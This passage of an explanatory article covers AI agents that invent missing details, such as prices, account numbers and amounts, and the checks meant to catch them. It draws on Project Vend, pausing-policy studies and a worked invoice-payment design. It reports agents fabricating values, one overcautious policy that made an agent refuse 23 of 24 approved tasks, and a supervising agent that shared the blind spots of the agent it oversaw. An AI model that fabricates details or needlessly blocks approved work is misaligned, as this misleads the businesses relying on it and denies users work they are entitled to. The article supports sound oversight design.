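These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones, but stronger models aren't necessarily better at judging gaps. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at stopping, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. A business should therefore repeat its own test whenever the model changes. Developers can also train models directly to handle gaps better. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model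 to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks.

### Do procedures and checks work?

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic found that forcing the agent, Claudius, to follow procedures was among its most effective changes. Earlier, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an overoptimistic delivery time. It gave these figures without checking them, which makes them close to invented details. The new instructions required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering. Prices went up and delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

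The report doesn't isolate how much of the improvement came from the procedures. It describes no trial without them and gives no count of invented details before and after. Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with newer models, improved the web search, and gave Claudius a customer database and the purchase price of each item in stock. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs told Latent Space that, with the latest models, Claudius had become better at avoiding quotes that were too low. Employees also grew tired of pressing it for discounts. The procedures were "forced" only in that Claudius was instructed to follow them.

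One of the other checks in the same phase worked badly. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to control Claudius's generosity. Seymour Cash denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. An agent that approves another agent's payments could have the same weakness.

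In a more controlled comparison, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave seven models 144 simulated tasks in staff administration and computer operations. In 120 of the tasks, the agent was supposed to pause because something was missing, unverified or unauthorised. In the other 24, the user had explicitly approved the action. They tested each model under three conditions: no pausing policy, a written policy, and a program that checked each tool call.

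The program gave the best results for safety. Agents using it paused in 87.5% to 91% of the tasks where they should have, depending on the model, and completed 75% to 92% of the approved tasks. Results with the written policy were much less predictable. GPT-4o paused more often with the policy but completed only one of the 24 approved tasks, compared with 19 with no policy and 22 with the program.

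The comparison has some weaknesses. Only 36 tasks involved a missing or unclear detail, and all were simulated. The agents without a policy were told to proceed efficiently and not delay, which may have made them look worse. The agents with the program were also told not to ask again for approval they already had, which may explain part of the gain in completed tasks. For missing details, the program checked only whether every required field had a value, so it would have let the timber yard's invented account number through.

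### Checks that people switch off

One objection to checks is that they slow an agent down, so somebody eventually turns them off. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian see the same danger, because people notice a delay at once, while the harm from an unchecked action comes later and is hard to trace. Their results support the objection, since one policy made an agent refuse 23 of 24 approved tasks, and few businesses would keep such a policy.

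The objection is strong against checking everything, but much weaker against checking a few fields in a few irreversible actions. The complete tasks in the pre-launch test show how often each check would stop correct work, and the owner can set a limit before launch, such as one needless stop in 20. Each stop should also leave a record. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest recording the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, and what happened next. If one rule causes most of the needless stops, the owner can fix that rule and leave the others on.

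### Inventions that pass the check

An agent can pass a format check with a well-formed invention, and the same is true of any check that looks only at the value itself. Compulsory fields, rules against placeholders and check digits all catch careless entries, but the timber yard's false account number would pass the first two and might well pass the third.

Even checks that look for a source can fail if the agent has already saved the invented detail. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that also appeared in the task's history and showed four judges the passages that contained them. Seeing the passages made all four judges more favourable to the wrong values on average. Three of them then each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59, while the largest accepted only two. Because a repeated error can look like evidence, the agent must not be able to write to the record that holds the truth.

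It also helps to work out the correct value before looking at the agent's. Ma and colleagues had a separate model read the full history without seeing the proposed value, then write down what the value should be and where it came from. In a controlled test, judges without this answer scored a correct value whose source was hidden from them above a visible wrong one only 40% to 49% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With the separate model's answer, they did so more than 98% of the time.

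### A design for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose the workshop has grown and its agent now pays 400 invoices a month. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

The owner first estimates how many invoices will have missing details. Each month, about 10 come from suppliers with no account in the register, and about 20 are scans with an unreadable total. In the pre-launch test, the agent invented a value in 20 of the 50 tasks with a detail removed, or 40%. At that rate, without any checks, it would invent about 12 details a month, including four account numbers and eight amounts. Because the test was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%, or about 8 to 16 invented details a month.

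The design has four stages:

1. *The agent chooses a supplier from the register.* Only the bookkeeper can edit the register. The agent reports nine of the 10 missing accounts, and she rings those suppliers. For the tenth invoice, the agent picks a supplier with a similar name.
2. *A program looks for the amount in the invoice and the email it came with.* The agent reports 12 of the 20 unreadable totals and invents the other eight. The program stops six of these, along with 16 correct amounts that it fails to find. Two invented amounts get through because they match unrelated figures in the email.
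3. *Payments wait for two days.* The bookkeeper reviews the 60 that are over £1,000 or have no purchase order, comparing each with the original document. These include two of the three remaining errors, and she notices such errors 80% of the time.
4. *The owner reads a monthly sample.* It consists of 20 random payments from the 340 that the bookkeeper did not review during the hold.

| Stage | Errors arriving | Errors caught | Errors left | Staff time each month |
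|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier register | 12 | 3 | 9 | 9 calls × 12 minutes = 1.8 hours |
| Amount check | 9 | 6 | 3 | 34 invoices × 3 minutes = 1.7 hours |
| Two-day hold | 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 60 payments × 2 minutes = 2 hours |
| Random sample, after payment | 1.4 | 0.06 | 1.34 | 20 payments × 6 minutes = 2 hours |

The checks take 7.5 hours a month, compared with 40 hours for reading all 400 payments at six minutes each. About 1.4 errors a month still reach the bank, or roughly 17 a year. If the amount check caught only four of the eight invented amounts instead of six, about 2.3 errors would get through each month.

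The random sample catches few errors by itself. If one of the 340 payments each month contains an error, the sample has about a 6% chance of including it in any month and about a 52% chance of including at least one over a year. The owner keeps the sample because the other figures are assumptions. If the first sample contains two errors, the real number is probably much higher than one, and the owner should stop the agent and find out why.

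Suppliers will report some of the errors that reach the bank. Every payment notice includes the bookkeeper's email address, so a supplier who receives too little, or nothing, can write to her directly. A supplier who receives too much may say nothing, so she also compares each supplier's monthly statement with the ledger.
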